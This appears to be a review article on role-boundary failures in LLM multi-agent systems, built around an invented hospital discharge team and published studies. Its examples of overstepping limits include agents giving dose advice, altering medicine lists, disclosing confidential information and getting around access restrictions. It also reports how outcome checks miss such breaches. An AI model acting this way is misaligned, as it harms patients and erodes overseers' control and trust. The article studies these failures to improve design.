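# Role specification and role-boundary failures in LLM multi-agent systems, with a hospital orchestrator as the example

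## Agents, orchestrators and the hospital example

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. An agent is such a model equipped with instructions, a task and tools (a search function, a calendar, a database), and it chooses its own next steps. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange messages to complete shared work. Designers usually divide that work by role. For example, one agent writes code and another tests it, or one reads a patient's chart and another books the follow-up. If the roles are vague or overlap, an agent may do another agent's work, and some work may not get done.

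### What makes something an agent

People use the word "agent" loosely, and Willison (2024) complained that most of them assume everyone else shares their definition. His blog note, *Building effective agents*, recommended a guide of the same name by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of the AI company Anthropic. The guide distinguishes workflows from agents by who picks the next step. In a workflow, a programmer has fixed the path in code beforehand and the model fills in each stage, whereas in an agent, the model directs the process and selects the tools as it goes.

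Ordinary software surrounds the model. The university textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness. The harness sends the model its instructions and the history so far, and the model returns text. If the text contains a request to use a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. This loop of planning, acting and observing continues until the model's output indicates that the task is finished or the loop reaches a step limit.

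The model produces only text, and the software around it turns some of that text into actions. Instructions can make the model less likely to request a particular action, but only the software can block the request.

### Pipelines, orchestrators and equals

The most predictable way to combine several model calls is a fixed pipeline, where each step works on the output of the one before. In Anthropic's example, one call writes an outline for a document, a check confirms that the outline meets certain criteria, and another call writes the text. A fixed pipeline suits jobs whose steps the designer can list in advance.

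An orchestrator is an agent or program that takes a whole job, divides it, assigns the parts to other agents and combines what they return. It is used for jobs that the designer can't divide in advance, typically ones like a change to a large piece of software, where the number of files to edit depends on the request. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) describe a weakness of this design in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body. If the orchestrator splits the job badly or picks the wrong specialist, the mistake reaches every agent further down, and those agents have little to check it against because they generally do not see the full task.

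Agents can also work as equals, with none in charge. Reid and colleagues describe two versions. In a swarm, the agents share one goal and communicate constantly. For example, several might forecast a threat from geopolitical, technical and legal angles. Swarms are prone to groupthink, because if one agent makes an error and another repeats it, the first can take that as agreement. In the second version, each agent has its own standing job and contacts the others when their work overlaps, as when the personnel, finance and IT departments each run an agent. Problems in this version are more likely to come from shared resources, or from a department's goal that conflicts with the organisation's.

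Real systems mix these layouts. For example, the stages of a pipeline can be agents. The order of the stages is fixed, but each agent decides how to carry out its own stage.

### Why divide the work at all

A single agent with enough tools could attempt many of these jobs alone. Schluntz and Zhang, writing for Anthropic, recommend starting with that or something simpler, and adding complexity only where it demonstrably improves results, because agents cost more, take longer and can compound their own errors.

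They do see a case for splitting the work. On tasks with several considerations, models generally do better when each consideration gets a separate call. A second model can also screen or criticise the first one's output. Reid and colleagues add an organisational reason, which may well be the stronger one in a hospital. Departments automate their own work at their own pace, then find that it depends on work done elsewhere. For example, an agent that processes new staff needs another agent to open their computer accounts and a third to set up their pay.

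Reid and colleagues warn that agents that are each safe when tested alone can still fail as a group because of how they interact.

### Job titles in prompts

The current habit of naming agents after occupations largely goes back to two systems from 2023 that imitated a software company. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) set up a Product Manager, an Architect, a Project Manager, an Engineer and a QA Engineer, who tests the code. Each role had a name, a profile, a goal and constraints. Tools also differed by role. The Product Manager could search the web, and the Engineer could run code. The agents worked in a fixed order and passed on documents in set formats. For example, the Architect received a requirements document and produced a system design.

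*Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) used the original MetaGPT code as a baseline. The roles ran in a fixed order, and each worked from the previous role's output without seeing the shared task environment. As a result, files accumulated where the Architect's early design had put them, which was not necessarily where the task expected them.

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assigned its agents the roles of chief executive, chief technology officer, programmer, reviewer and tester. At each stage, from design through coding to testing, two agents conversed, one giving instructions and the other proposing solutions, until they agreed or reached ten rounds. Without special prompting, such pairs were liable to "role flipping", in which the instructing and assisting agents swap places.

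To test whether the job titles helped, Qian and colleagues deleted the roles from all the agents' prompts. The share of programs that ran fell from 88 to 58 percent, and a combined quality score fell from 0.40 to 0.22, the lowest of any version they tried. The agents' conversations suggest that the role descriptions changed how they worked. A programmer told to prefer graphical interfaces built them, but it wrote command-line programs without that instruction. A reviewer described as careful about bugs was more likely to find them.

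That is fair evidence that a role description changes what a model writes, at least for ChatGPT-3.5, a model far weaker than today's, but poor evidence that dividing work among agents improves results by itself. On the same quality score, a single-agent system reached 0.14 and MetaGPT, with its five roles, only 0.15. ChatDev scored 0.40 but used about 148 seconds and 23,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per program, against 16 seconds and 7,000 tokens for the single agent. The ChatDev team also devised the score, and Hong and colleagues claimed that MetaGPT produces more coherent software than chat-based systems. Van Duijn and colleagues note that when a team of agents does better, the cause may be the collaboration, the wording of the role prompts or simply the extra computation. Neither the ChatDev team nor the MetaGPT team measured whether an agent kept to its job.

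### Four things that "role" runs together

*Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025) reproduces ChatDev's prompt for its chief executive. The prompt first tells the model that it is the Chief Executive Officer, then lists its main responsibilities, which include deciding what to do about users' requests and important policy questions, and serving as "leader, manager, and executor". These two sentences name no tools and set no limits. Van Duijn and colleagues define an assigned role as a persona, an objective and a protocol for interacting, which also leaves open what the agent can access or change and whose decision counts.

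A persona is an instruction to write as a particular kind of person. If a developer's only instruction to a chatbot is "you are a pharmacist", the chatbot will write like one and may well say that it approves a prescription. But it has no duty to check anyone's medicines, no connection to a prescribing system and no authority to approve anything.

A responsibility is a duty to get something done. For example, an agent with no persona might be instructed to book a blood test on a date that a nurse will choose. If the booking system rejects its login, the agent is still responsible for the booking, though it has neither the access to make it nor the authority to choose the date. The agent could report the problem or look for a workaround, and its instructions should specify which.

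A permission is an operation that the access rules allow, such as reading laboratory results or writing to a calendar. An agent that summarises documents may run under an office account that can also delete them. A deletion would succeed even though nobody asked the agent to delete anything or left it to judge which files should go. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) also separates permission from availability: authorisation governs what an agent may do, regardless of which tools it can call.

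An agent has the authority to decide when its decision binds others. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses "authority" more broadly, for the power to perform operations or to make binding decisions over protected resources. Its banking example shows how these two powers can be separated. In one version of the bank, a case handler can pay compensation to a client directly. In another, the case handler can only request the payment, and a separate payment reviewer can only approve it. The reviewer cannot start a payment, but no payment goes out without its approval. If the reviewer has no persona and nobody has told it to watch for requests, its approval is still binding, and the client is left waiting for the payment.

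Permission and authority are the easiest of the four to confuse because they usually coincide. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent whose developers tested it under certain market conditions. When a severe disruption hits the market, the model, its tools and its login stay the same, but the tests no longer justify letting it trade alone. Shajari would then restrict it to smaller positions, require human approval or let it only make recommendations. Unless someone changes the access rules, the agent can keep placing orders it no longer has the authority to place.

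### The hospital case

The hospital, patient and agents in the following case are invented, but some real products have a similar layout, including Microsoft's Healthcare Agent Orchestrator.

A 74-year-old patient is going home from hospital on warfarin, a blood thinner, and a new antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect, raising the risk of bleeding. The case doesn't name the antibiotic and assumes this interaction, which a real team would look up in a drug reference. A blood test to show how quickly the patient's blood clots is due within three days. The laboratory is still working on a urine culture, which grows bacteria from a sample to identify them and find out which antibiotics work against them. The result will arrive after the patient has left, and it may show that the antibiotic is the wrong one.

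An orchestrator and five agents prepare the discharge, alongside two people.

| Member of the team | Job in one line |
|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Divides the discharge into tasks, assigns them and combines the results |
| Records agent | Reads the chart and writes up the hospital stay |
| Medication agent | Compares the patient's medicine lists and flags problems |
| Results agent | Keeps track of laboratory tests |
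| Scheduling agent | Books tests and appointments |
| Patient-message agent | Writes to the patient and handles the replies |
| Physician | Prescribes, and signs the discharge |
| Pharmacist | Reviews the medicines and advises the physician |

The discharge involves eight tasks:

1. Summarise the stay.
2. Reconcile the medicines, which means comparing what the patient took before admission with what the hospital prescribed and settling one correct list.
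3. Check that list for interactions.
4. List the results still pending.
5. Book the blood test.
6. Act on the culture result after discharge.
7. Explain the plan to the patient.
8. Answer the patient's questions, or escalate them to a person.

The tasks depend on each other. The date of the blood test matters because of the interaction found in the medicine check, so the Scheduling agent needs that result. If the culture leads to a different antibiotic, the interaction check is out of date, and perhaps the blood test and the explanation to the patient are too.

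The one-line jobs look sensible and may be enough for booking the blood test, but they don't specify who checks for drug interactions. The Medication agent and the pharmacist could both claim that task, or each could leave it to the other. The culture result is a more serious problem because it arrives when the discharge looks finished. The Results agent may well register it, but only the physician can prescribe a different antibiotic, and the Results agent's job doesn't include calling the physician.

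## What counts as a role-boundary failure, and how often it is recorded

The one-line jobs in the hospital case are too thin to settle whether an agent has overstepped. The Medication agent "compares the patient's medicine lists and flags problems". If it notices that the antibiotic strengthens the warfarin and lowers the warfarin dose itself, that line neither allows nor forbids the change. Before anyone can call it a failure, someone has to write down what the agent must do and what it must not do. For three of the invented agents, a first version might read:

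| Agent | Must | Must not |
|---|---|---|
| Medication agent | Check the agreed medicine list against a drug reference and report every interaction to the pharmacist | Change a prescription |
| Results agent | Give the physician a list of pending tests before the patient leaves | Recommend a treatment |
| Patient-message agent | Forward any question about doses to the pharmacist | Give advice on doses |

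### The definition

A role-boundary failure happens when an agent does something its role excludes or fails to do something its role requires. The Medication agent oversteps its role if it lowers the dose, and neglects a duty if it finds the interaction but never reports it.

An excluded act usually appears as a tool call or a sentence in the trace, the record of a run's messages and actions. An omission leaves no entry, so a reviewer can find it only by checking the trace for each of the agent's duties.

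Much of what an agent does is neither required nor excluded by its role, and doing it is not a failure. Leaving a task undone is also not a role failure if no role includes that task. For example, no role in the table includes acting on the culture result. If nobody acts on it, the patient may be harmed even though every agent kept to its role, and the fault is in the design.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) use a similar definition in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* Their MAST list of failure modes includes "disobey role specification", which covers any failure to keep to the responsibilities and constraints of an assigned role. One of their examples comes from ChatDev, a simulated software company, where the chief product officer agent ended a conversation without the chief executive agent's agreement. The chief executive's original prompt calls it a decision-maker but doesn't give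 it the final say, which Cemri and colleagues added later. Unless another prompt contained such a rule, the product officer broke no written rule, and under the stricter definition used here the fault was a gap in the specification.

### Telling it apart from other faults

MAST has separate labels for disobeying the task specification, drifting off task and withholding information. Any of these can look like a role failure, as can an ordinary mistake.

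A task is a single job, whereas a role applies to every job the agent takes on. If the orchestrator asks for a one-page summary and the Records agent writes four pages, it has disobeyed the task but stayed within its role. In the harder case, the orchestrator instructs the Patient-message agent to tell the patient how much warfarin to take, and the agent breaks its role by obeying. One way to check for a role failure is to ask whether the act would still be wrong if the task's instructions were ignored.

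Derailment means moving away from the intended objective. A Patient-message agent that answers a question about a blood test and then starts talking about hospital parking has drifted, which does little harm and is not a role failure. But if the conversation moves on to tiredness and the agent then advises the patient to skip tonight's tablet, that advice is a role failure.

One of MAST's own examples of withholding information is a borderline case. In HyperAgent, a programming system, a Planner directs other agents, including a Navigator that searches the code. While working on a bug in a plotting library, the Navigator also came up with a possible fix, but it sent the Planner only the code it had found. Cemri and colleagues labelled the run as both disobeying the role and withholding information. Yet they describe thinking about solutions as "not required", which does not mean forbidden.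 If the Navigator's role allows it to propose fixes, coming up with one was not a failure, and withholding it was a role failure only if the Navigator was required to report such ideas. If the role forbids proposing fixes, not sending it was arguably correct.

An agent can also make a mistake while doing its job. If the Medication agent looks up the antibiotic, misreads the entry and reports no interaction, that is an ordinary error. If it reports no interaction without looking anything up, the pharmacist gets the same report, but the agent has skipped a check its role requires. A reviewer can tell the two apart only from the trace, which shows whether the agent queried the drug reference.

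### How often MAST records it

Cemri and colleagues developed MAST, a list of 14 failure modes, while studying why teams of agents fail. The seven open-source systems they examined failed on between 41 and 87 percent of their tasks. Six experts first read 150 traces from five of the systems and noted whatever went wrong, without a predefined list of failures. This took each expert more than 20 hours. The team sorted the notes into a draft list. Three annotators then labelled five traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions, and they repeated this twice with new traces.

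The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. The annotators reached 0.88, which is high, but only on 15 traces and after settling the definitions among themselves. More reassuringly, human annotators in a later round reached 0.79 on two systems that had not been used to draw up the list.

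Labelling all 1,642 traces by hand would have taken too long, so a language model, OpenAI's o1, labelled them. The traces cover programming, mathematics and general-assistant tasks.

"Disobey role specification" accounts for 1.5 percent of the failures in the latest version of the MAST study. Only withholding information is rarer, at 0.85 percent. The most common failure is needless repetition of steps, at 15.7 percent, and disobeying the task accounts for 11.8 percent. The April 2025 version, based on just over 200 traces, gave 0.5 percent for disobeying the role. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) also reports 1.5 percent for its own runs, but it should not count as a second measurement because its other figures match MAST's almost exactly.

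The 14 percentages add up to 100, so each is a share of all labels, not of runs. When ChatDev ran on CodeLlama, a small model from 2023, the role label appeared in 45 of 100 runs but made up less than 6 percent of the labels, because the average run had eight different failures. With Qwen2.5-Coder, a stronger model, the role label appeared in 4 of ChatDev's 100 runs. In MetaGPT, which passes set documents from role to role, the label appeared in 12 runs with CodeLlama and 1 with Qwen.

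So the rate depends heavily on the model and the system around it. The other runs used models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 families, which are also well behind those of 2026, so a current system could have a very different rate.

### Other counts, and why they don't compare

Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, counted problems reported in the public issue lists of open-source projects, where users and developers describe bugs and discuss repairs. They collected 22,848 closed issues from 21 popular projects, including ChatDev and MetaGPT. They then filtered out issues unrelated to agents working together, using a language model and checking by hand, which left 944.

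Role problems made up 36 of the 944, or 3.8 percent: 30 errors in assigning roles and 6 wrong role labels. Both descriptions suggest a fault in how the software sets up roles, rather than an agent overstepping a role it received correctly. Setup faults may well be easier to notice. The count also includes only problems that someone thought worth reporting, and a programming agent that does another agent's work well is unlikely to prompt a complaint.

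Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELDA*, reviewed 55 studies and compiled 36 types of exception, meaning events that disrupt an agent's work. One is "role violation", which they group with missing information, communication problems and conflicts between agents, citing a single earlier study for all four. They place role violation in the execution phase, when agents call tools and produce output, whereas MAST puts disobeying the role under system design. The two placements are compatible, since a vague role written before a run can cause a breach during it. But a developer who follows *SHIELDA* will look for a way to recover during the run, while one who follows MAST will probably look at the prompts.

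| Source | What it counted | Role problems |
|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues, whole collection | Failure labels on 1,642 runs | 1.5% of labels |
| Cemri and colleagues, ChatDev with CodeLlama | Runs with at least one such label | 45 of 100 runs |
| Rehman and colleagues | Issues reported by users and developers | 3.8% of 944 issues |
| Zhou and colleagues | Types of exception in the literature | 1 of 36 types, with no frequency |

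Role problems make up 1.5 percent of the errors a model judge marked in test runs and 3.8 percent of the problems people chose to report from real projects. The second figure falls if people report more problems of other kinds. Because the percentages are shares of different things, the table doesn't show that role problems are more than twice as common in real projects as in tests. Neither figure is the chance that an agent will break its role on a given task.

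### Why a low count may mislead

MAST's labels describe the visible error, and a neglected duty usually has a more specific label than "disobey role specification". If a reviewer agent approves code without reading it, an annotator would probably choose "no or incomplete verification", which makes up 8.2 percent of the failures. An agent that is supposed to collect requirements but guesses instead of asking fits "fail to ask for clarification", at 6.8 percent. The study doesn't record in how many of these cases the agent neglected a duty written into its role. Still, 1.5 percent is probably too low for role-boundary failures as defined here, because many of the omissions are likely to be under other labels.

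The model judge adds its own errors. When its prompt included examples of labelled failures, o1 reached a kappa of 0.77 against the human experts. It missed about a quarter of the failures they had marked, and about one in six of its labels was wrong. Without the examples, kappa fell to 0.58. These figures pool all 14 modes, so they don't show how well the judge recognises role failures. Cemri and colleagues warn that a model may confuse failures that have similar symptoms but different causes.

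Small error rates matter more when a label is rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 runs contain a role failure. A judge that catches 77 percent of them finds about 8. If it also wrongly applies the label to 1 percent of the other 990 runs, it adds about 10 false cases, so more than half of the role failures it records are mistakes. This would not show up in overall accuracy, because a judge that never used the label would still be right about 99 percent of the runs.

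The filtering of the open-source issues has a similar problem. On a sample of 500 issues, the model's choices matched those of the human reviewers 90.4 percent of the time. The reviewers marked 102 issues as relevant and the model marked 110, with 48 disagreements, so the model missed 20 of the reviewers' issues and added 28 of its own. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.71, a weaker result than the 90.4 percent suggests. Rehman and colleagues were right not to rely on the model alone.

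*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) points out that two models can agree with each other without agreeing with human experts, so checking one model judge against another doesn't solve the problem. The paper's method builds a new list of failure labels for each system from that system's traces. On TRAIL, a benchmark where experts had already marked the failures, annotators using the new list came closer to the experts' labels than annotators using the benchmark's own list. The list of labels therefore affects how many failures are counted in the same runs.

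Small samples can also miss rare failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 6 broad categories and 26 detailed labels. A random sample of 50 runs contained every broad category but only about 81 percent of the detailed labels, and even 2,000 runs did not always contain all of them. Poor information sharing was among the slowest labels to appear. A hospital that reads 50 traces and finds no role failures has learned little about a failure that occurs once in a hundred runs, since a sample that size misses it about 60 percent of the time.

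### When the result is right and the conduct is wrong

All these counts start from something that looked wrong to a judge or a user. A run that ends well attracts less attention, though it may contain a breach. MAST's data include successful runs that contain failures, most of them harmless. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) gives a more serious example.

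The researchers studied agents that act for different people or organisations, such as a buyer's agent dealing with a seller's. Each agent ran in its own isolated environment with private documents, tools and instructions, and could reach the others only through a message service. The researchers recorded more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios, which ranged from cooperative legal work to contract negotiations. They used recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

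For each run, the researchers examined the log of what each agent had done, checked whether the finished work was correct, and scored how each agent had behaved in its messages. They used automatic tagging to pick out events in the traces, then grouped these into failure modes and checked the important ones against the logs. The resulting list, A2-Failures, has 20 modes in four groups: finding and using other agents, keeping records consistent, verifying claims, and conduct. Several of the conduct modes are role-boundary failures under the definition above, such as when an agent discloses something it was instructed to keep private or acts on an approval that has expired.

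In one scenario, a vendor's agent and a client's agent negotiated compensation for a service outage. Both filed a settlement of $24,000, and it passed all ten outcome checks, five for each side. The vendor's five covered whether its agent had:

- filed a settlement
- stayed within the credit it had authority to offer
- included an amendment to the service agreement
- matched the client's amount
- acknowledged the full outage

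None of the ten concerned confidentiality. The vendor's agent had broken its instructions by revealing the cause of the incident in messages arguing against the credit the client wanted. A separate judge of conduct gave the agent 4 out of 10.

The exact score matters less than the disclosure, which anyone can read in the messages. If the researchers had relied only on the ten checks, they would have recorded a complete success.

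An outcome score can reward a breach. In one set of tasks, agents needed information from the web, but only some had access. A team without access could still pass if one of its agents found a way around the restriction. In the legal scenarios, the score depended mostly on the lead agent, which wrote the final document. Replacing the lead changed the score, but replacing the specialists produced about as many gains as losses, so a specialist could neglect its duties with little effect on the score. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that evaluators should assess each agent separately, against the instructions and interests of whoever it works for.

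Their study can't show how often role failures happen, because they claim only to show which failures occur and acknowledge that their tagging may have missed some. They also tested each model only with software that suits it, so they can't fully separate the model's effects from the software's. Their agents often had opposing interests, which gave some of them a reason to conceal or mislead. The agents in a hospital discharge all work for the same organisation, so they should have less reason to do that.

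Outcome scoring would still miss some role-boundary failures. The invented discharge could pass sensible checks for a complete summary, a single medicine list, a booked blood test and a clear message to the patient, even if the Patient-message agent had answered the patient's question about the warfarin dose instead of forwarding it to the pharmacist. To find that failure, someone would have to compare the agent's messages with its "must" and "must not" rules.

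## How unclear and overlapping roles lead agents outside their remit

Suppose the hospital had started with looser rules than the "must" and "must not" rules in the previous section. The draft below, invented like the rest of the case, is one a busy team might well approve.

| Agent | Faulty draft of its role |
|---|---|
| Records agent | "Summarise the hospital stay and list the patient's current medicines." |
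| Medication agent | "Compare the patient's medicine lists, settle the current list and make sure the prescription is safe." |
| Scheduling agent | "Book the follow-up blood test." |
| Patient-message agent | "Explain the discharge plan and support the patient with medicines." |

Anyone who has worked in a hospital would probably fill in the missing limits without noticing. An agent may fill them in differently.

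### A vague verb

The day after going home, the patient writes that the antibiotic's leaflet mentions warfarin and asks whether to take less warfarin. The Patient-message agent has the discharge plan, which records the interaction between the two medicines. Its role covers the question because it is about medicines. "Support" could mean reminding the patient to take a tablet, explaining what warfarin does, or advising on a dose, and the draft doesn't rule out any of these. The most direct answer to the patient's question is a dose, so the agent tells the patient to halve the warfarin until the blood test.

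Too little warfarin can leave a patient at risk of clots, and only the physician can prescribe a change. The physician doesn't know about the new dose, so a low reading on the blood test will look like the effect of the full dose.

The error comes from the words "support the patient with medicines", which give an aim and a subject but don't specify what the agent should do or which decisions about medicines it may make. "Explain the discharge plan", in the same sentence, is much safer because it assumes a plan that somebody else has made. The agent broke no written rule, so under the strict definition the draft is at fault. If the role had listed the permitted kinds of message and required dose questions to go to the pharmacist, the same reply would have been a clear breach.

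People who delegate work to a single agent have similar trouble. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a classification of failures in delegated work, quotes a user who wanted an agent "to stay in an advisory role" but found that it had changed the work itself. If a user asks only for "help with" a document, the agent can't infer from the request that editing is off limits.

### Two agents with the same decision

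Suppose the patient took an anti-inflammatory painkiller before admission, and the hospital stopped it because it raises the risk of bleeding. The Records agent lists the "current medicines" from the admission notes, which include the painkiller. The Medication agent compares the admission list with the hospital's prescriptions and leaves the painkiller off its own list. The family doctor then receives a summary of the stay that lists the painkiller as current, while the patient receives the list without it.

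In the draft, "current" could mean current at admission or at discharge, and both agents have the job of producing the list. Defining "current" would remove this conflict, but the agents could still disagree about another medicine because each would still decide separately. The orchestrator can't settle the conflict by picking one list, because that would be a clinical decision outside its role.

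*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports the same pattern in teams of programming agents, which sometimes claimed the same task at the same time and implemented it differently. Conflicting code may at least stop a program from running, but two plausible medicine lists produce no error message, and the family doctor and the patient may never compare them.

Some duplication is useful. A second agent can check the first agent's list and report any differences, as long as it doesn't issue its own list.

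### An unassigned task

The blood test result is another gap in the discharge, along with the culture result. One of the eight tasks is to book the test, but none is to act on its result. Suppose the laboratory sends the result to the Scheduling agent because that agent booked the test. The reading is slightly high, the patient has asked for news, and no other agent has answered. The Scheduling agent tells the patient in writing that the result is close to normal and that nothing needs to change.

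Developers train models to be useful to whoever is asking, so an agent facing an unanswered request probably leans towards answering it. The draft neither assigns the Scheduling agent to interpret results nor forbids it from doing so. Instructing the agent to be less helpful would be a poor fix, because the patient would then hear nothing.

Agents sometimes ask before taking on another agent's work. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* describes a run in which an agent with no tasks left repeatedly asked whether it could have some of a colleague's. It waited for an answer, as a designer would want, but 45 percent of the replies in that run achieved nothing.

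*Babysitting AI Agents* counts 498 cases in which an agent acted outside the intended scope of its task, 276 in which it took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking, and 52 in which it went beyond its intended role. The role count may be lower partly because people using a single agent usually give it a task and may never mention a role.

### A role that fades as the conversation grows

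An agent can start with a precise role and still lose it. CAMEL was one of the first systems to pair language models in conversation. Van Duijn and colleagues describe it as two models with predefined roles working together on a goal such as a coding task. In 2023, CAMEL's developers reported role flipping, in which the instructing and assisting agents swap roles, and they added to the prompt an order never to flip roles. The ChatDev team later had to guard against the same swap.

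Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026), in *ATC*, offer a plausible explanation for why agents step outside their roles. An agent's role prompt stays the same length while the conversation fills up with other agents' planning, searching and checking. A 100-word role prompt makes up half the text after one 100-word message, but about 9 percent after ten. The model produces its next words from all of this text, so it may start to imitate the other agents. The prompt's share of the text is only a rough guide to its influence, since models don't give every word equal weight.

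To test whether agents drift towards other roles in particular, Maliha and colleagues measured how far each message fell outside its author's role and how much it resembled the other roles. The correlation between the two measures was 0.76. This supports drift towards other roles less strongly than its size suggests, because both measures come from the same numerical representation of the message. The "other roles" are also all the remaining roles combined, so a message that leaves one role has a good chance of resembling some other.

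### The echoing study

In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) studied conversations between two agents with different interests. A customer agent and a seller agent booked hotel rooms, traded cars or arranged supplies for a business. Each had its own instructions, tools and goals, and could see only the other's messages. The researchers paired 22 versions of the customer agent with three of the seller, for 66 configurations. They added a medical consultation between a doctor agent and a patient agent as a fourth domain, and collected more than 2,500 conversations.

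An agent is "echoing" when it abandons its own role and takes on its partner's language or aims. In one hotel booking, the customer agent began to write as if it worked for the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel agent accepted. If the customer had been human, the mistake would probably have gone no further.

GPT-4o judged whether an agent had echoed in the 93 percent of conversations that reached a normal end, such as a completed booking. Human reviewers checked 150 of its verdicts and agreed with 91.1 percent. A simple check for completion would therefore have passed every conversation with reported echoing.

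The rates in the three commercial domains varied enormously between models.

| Model of the customer agent | Conversations with echoing |
|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 64–73%, depending on the domain |
| GPT-4o | 17–58%, depending on the domain |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13%, depending on the domain |
| GPT-5 | 2–10%, depending on the domain |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% on average |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 9.1% on average |

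Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, echoed in 32.8 percent of conversations, compared with 37.7 percent for other models. The rate barely changed with reasoning effort, at 32.7 percent for low, 32.8 percent for medium and 32.9 percent for high.

Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, which fits the idea that agents gradually lose their role. But seven turns is not a safe limit, because GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 seldom echoed but started around the third or fourth turn when they did. Most conversations lasted only nine or ten turns, so the average start was close to the end.

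Two other results suggest that fading is only part of the cause. Customer agents echoed more than seller agents, although both roles had been in the conversation equally long. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that the models' training favours the business side of such exchanges. They also restated the agents' roles at intervals, which should help if the roles have faded, but the conversations became disordered.

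Echoing was rarer in the medical consultations. GPT-5 echoed in 2 percent of them, the Gemini-2.5 models in 15 to 18 percent, and Llama-3.1-8B in 30 percent. The other models did not echo at all. The researchers think the clear difference in status between doctor and patient may help the agents keep their roles. Llama-3.1-8B was one of the steadier models in the commercial domains but the worst in the medical one, so a hospital can't rely on an echoing rate measured in another kind of work.

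It may also be harder to judge whether an agent has stepped outside its role in the invented hospital team than in a conversation between a doctor and a patient, because the team's Medication agent and pharmacist discuss the same medicines in much the same language. Shekkizhar and colleagues warn that in advisory work, ordinary sharing of knowledge can look like one party taking over the other's role.

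The most effective remedy in the study was changing the message format. Each reply had to contain two fields, one for the agent's role and one for its message, and the software passed on only the message. Echoing fell to 9 percent. The format probably works by reminding the agent of its role just before it writes the message.

The researchers tested the format only on GPT and Claude Sonnet models, because the Gemini models could not combine it with tools. The test therefore excluded Gemini-2.5-Flash, the model with the highest rate, so the fall was not from 70 percent to 9 percent.

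### A duty without the authority to carry it out

The Medication agent's draft role ends with "make sure the prescription is safe". The agent can find the interaction and report it to the pharmacist, but only the physician can change the prescription. If the pharmacist has not replied by the time the patient is due to leave, the agent can stop with its duty unfulfilled or keep sending reminders. It can also enter a lower warfarin dose in the medicine list, which it controls.

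Only the third option appears to make the patient safe without anyone else's help, so the wording encourages the agent to choose it. The medicine list would then not match the prescription. Software that blocks changes to prescriptions would not prevent this, because writing the list is the agent's own job. Wording the duty as "Report every interaction to the pharmacist" avoids the problem, because the agent can do that by itself.

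Maliha and colleagues tested something close to this in a team of twelve agents built on at least five model families. The tasks came from EntCollabBench, a set of simulated office workflows with permissions and approvals. With only their role prompts, the agents completed 59.2 percent of the tasks. In one variation, the researchers sent a correct intermediate result through an agent that lacked the authority to act on it, and success fell to 39.8 percent. In another, they asked an agent to do a different agent's job, and success fell to 42.5 percent.

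These drops in performance show that misplaced authority disrupts the work, but not how often an agent overstepped its role, because an agent that correctly refused to act could also leave the task unfinished.

### Does the wording cause the failures?

It is easy to trace an error to a sentence in an invented case, but showing that wording causes such errors in real systems requires an experiment. The experiment would keep the model, tools and tasks the same, vary how clear the role description is, and count how often agents act outside their roles. Few such experiments exist. A second experiment would test overlap by giving a decision to one agent in half the runs and to two agents in the other half. No published experiment appears to vary overlap alone.

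The echoing study comes closest to the first design. Shekkizhar and colleagues wrote each customer role in three ways and kept the tasks, tools and models the same. The shortest version told the agent only that it was a customer booking a hotel room. The second added that it needed accommodation and wanted good value. The third also told it that it represented only the customer's interests and was not responsible for the hotel's revenue. Clearer boundaries helped a little overall, but Gemini-2.5-Flash stayed between 64 and 73 percent with all three versions, and the OpenAI models gave mixed results.

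All three versions, even the shortest, made clear which side the agent was on. None left the limits of the job open, as "Support the patient with medicines" does, so this result does not show that vague roles are harmless.

Adding examples had a larger effect. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Own Role*, ran ChatDev on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and found that at least one agent did another role's work in 42.67 percent of tasks. After they added prompt examples of agents both keeping to their roles and overstepping them, the rate fell to 25.92 percent. In MetaGPT with a small Llama model, it fell from 25.33 to 18.75 percent. This is fair evidence that the content of a role prompt affects how often agents overstep. But the examples also made the prompts longer and gave the models something to copy, so clarity may not explain the whole effect.

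The study also shows that an agent can overstep its role even when the rule is clear. ChatDev's code reviewer had instructions to give only comments and suggestions, but in one run it gave its comments and then wrote a new version of the program.

Repeating the role seems to help less. When Maliha and colleagues attached a role field to every message in their twelve-agent team, the share of turns a judge considered consistent with the agent's role rose from 67.4 to 72.6 percent. A fixed order of work raised it to 78.2 percent. The role field resembles the remedy in the echoing study, which appeared to work much better. The two studies measured different things in different kinds of team, so a developer would have to test the role field before relying on it.

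Several other experiments come up in this debate but answer different questions:

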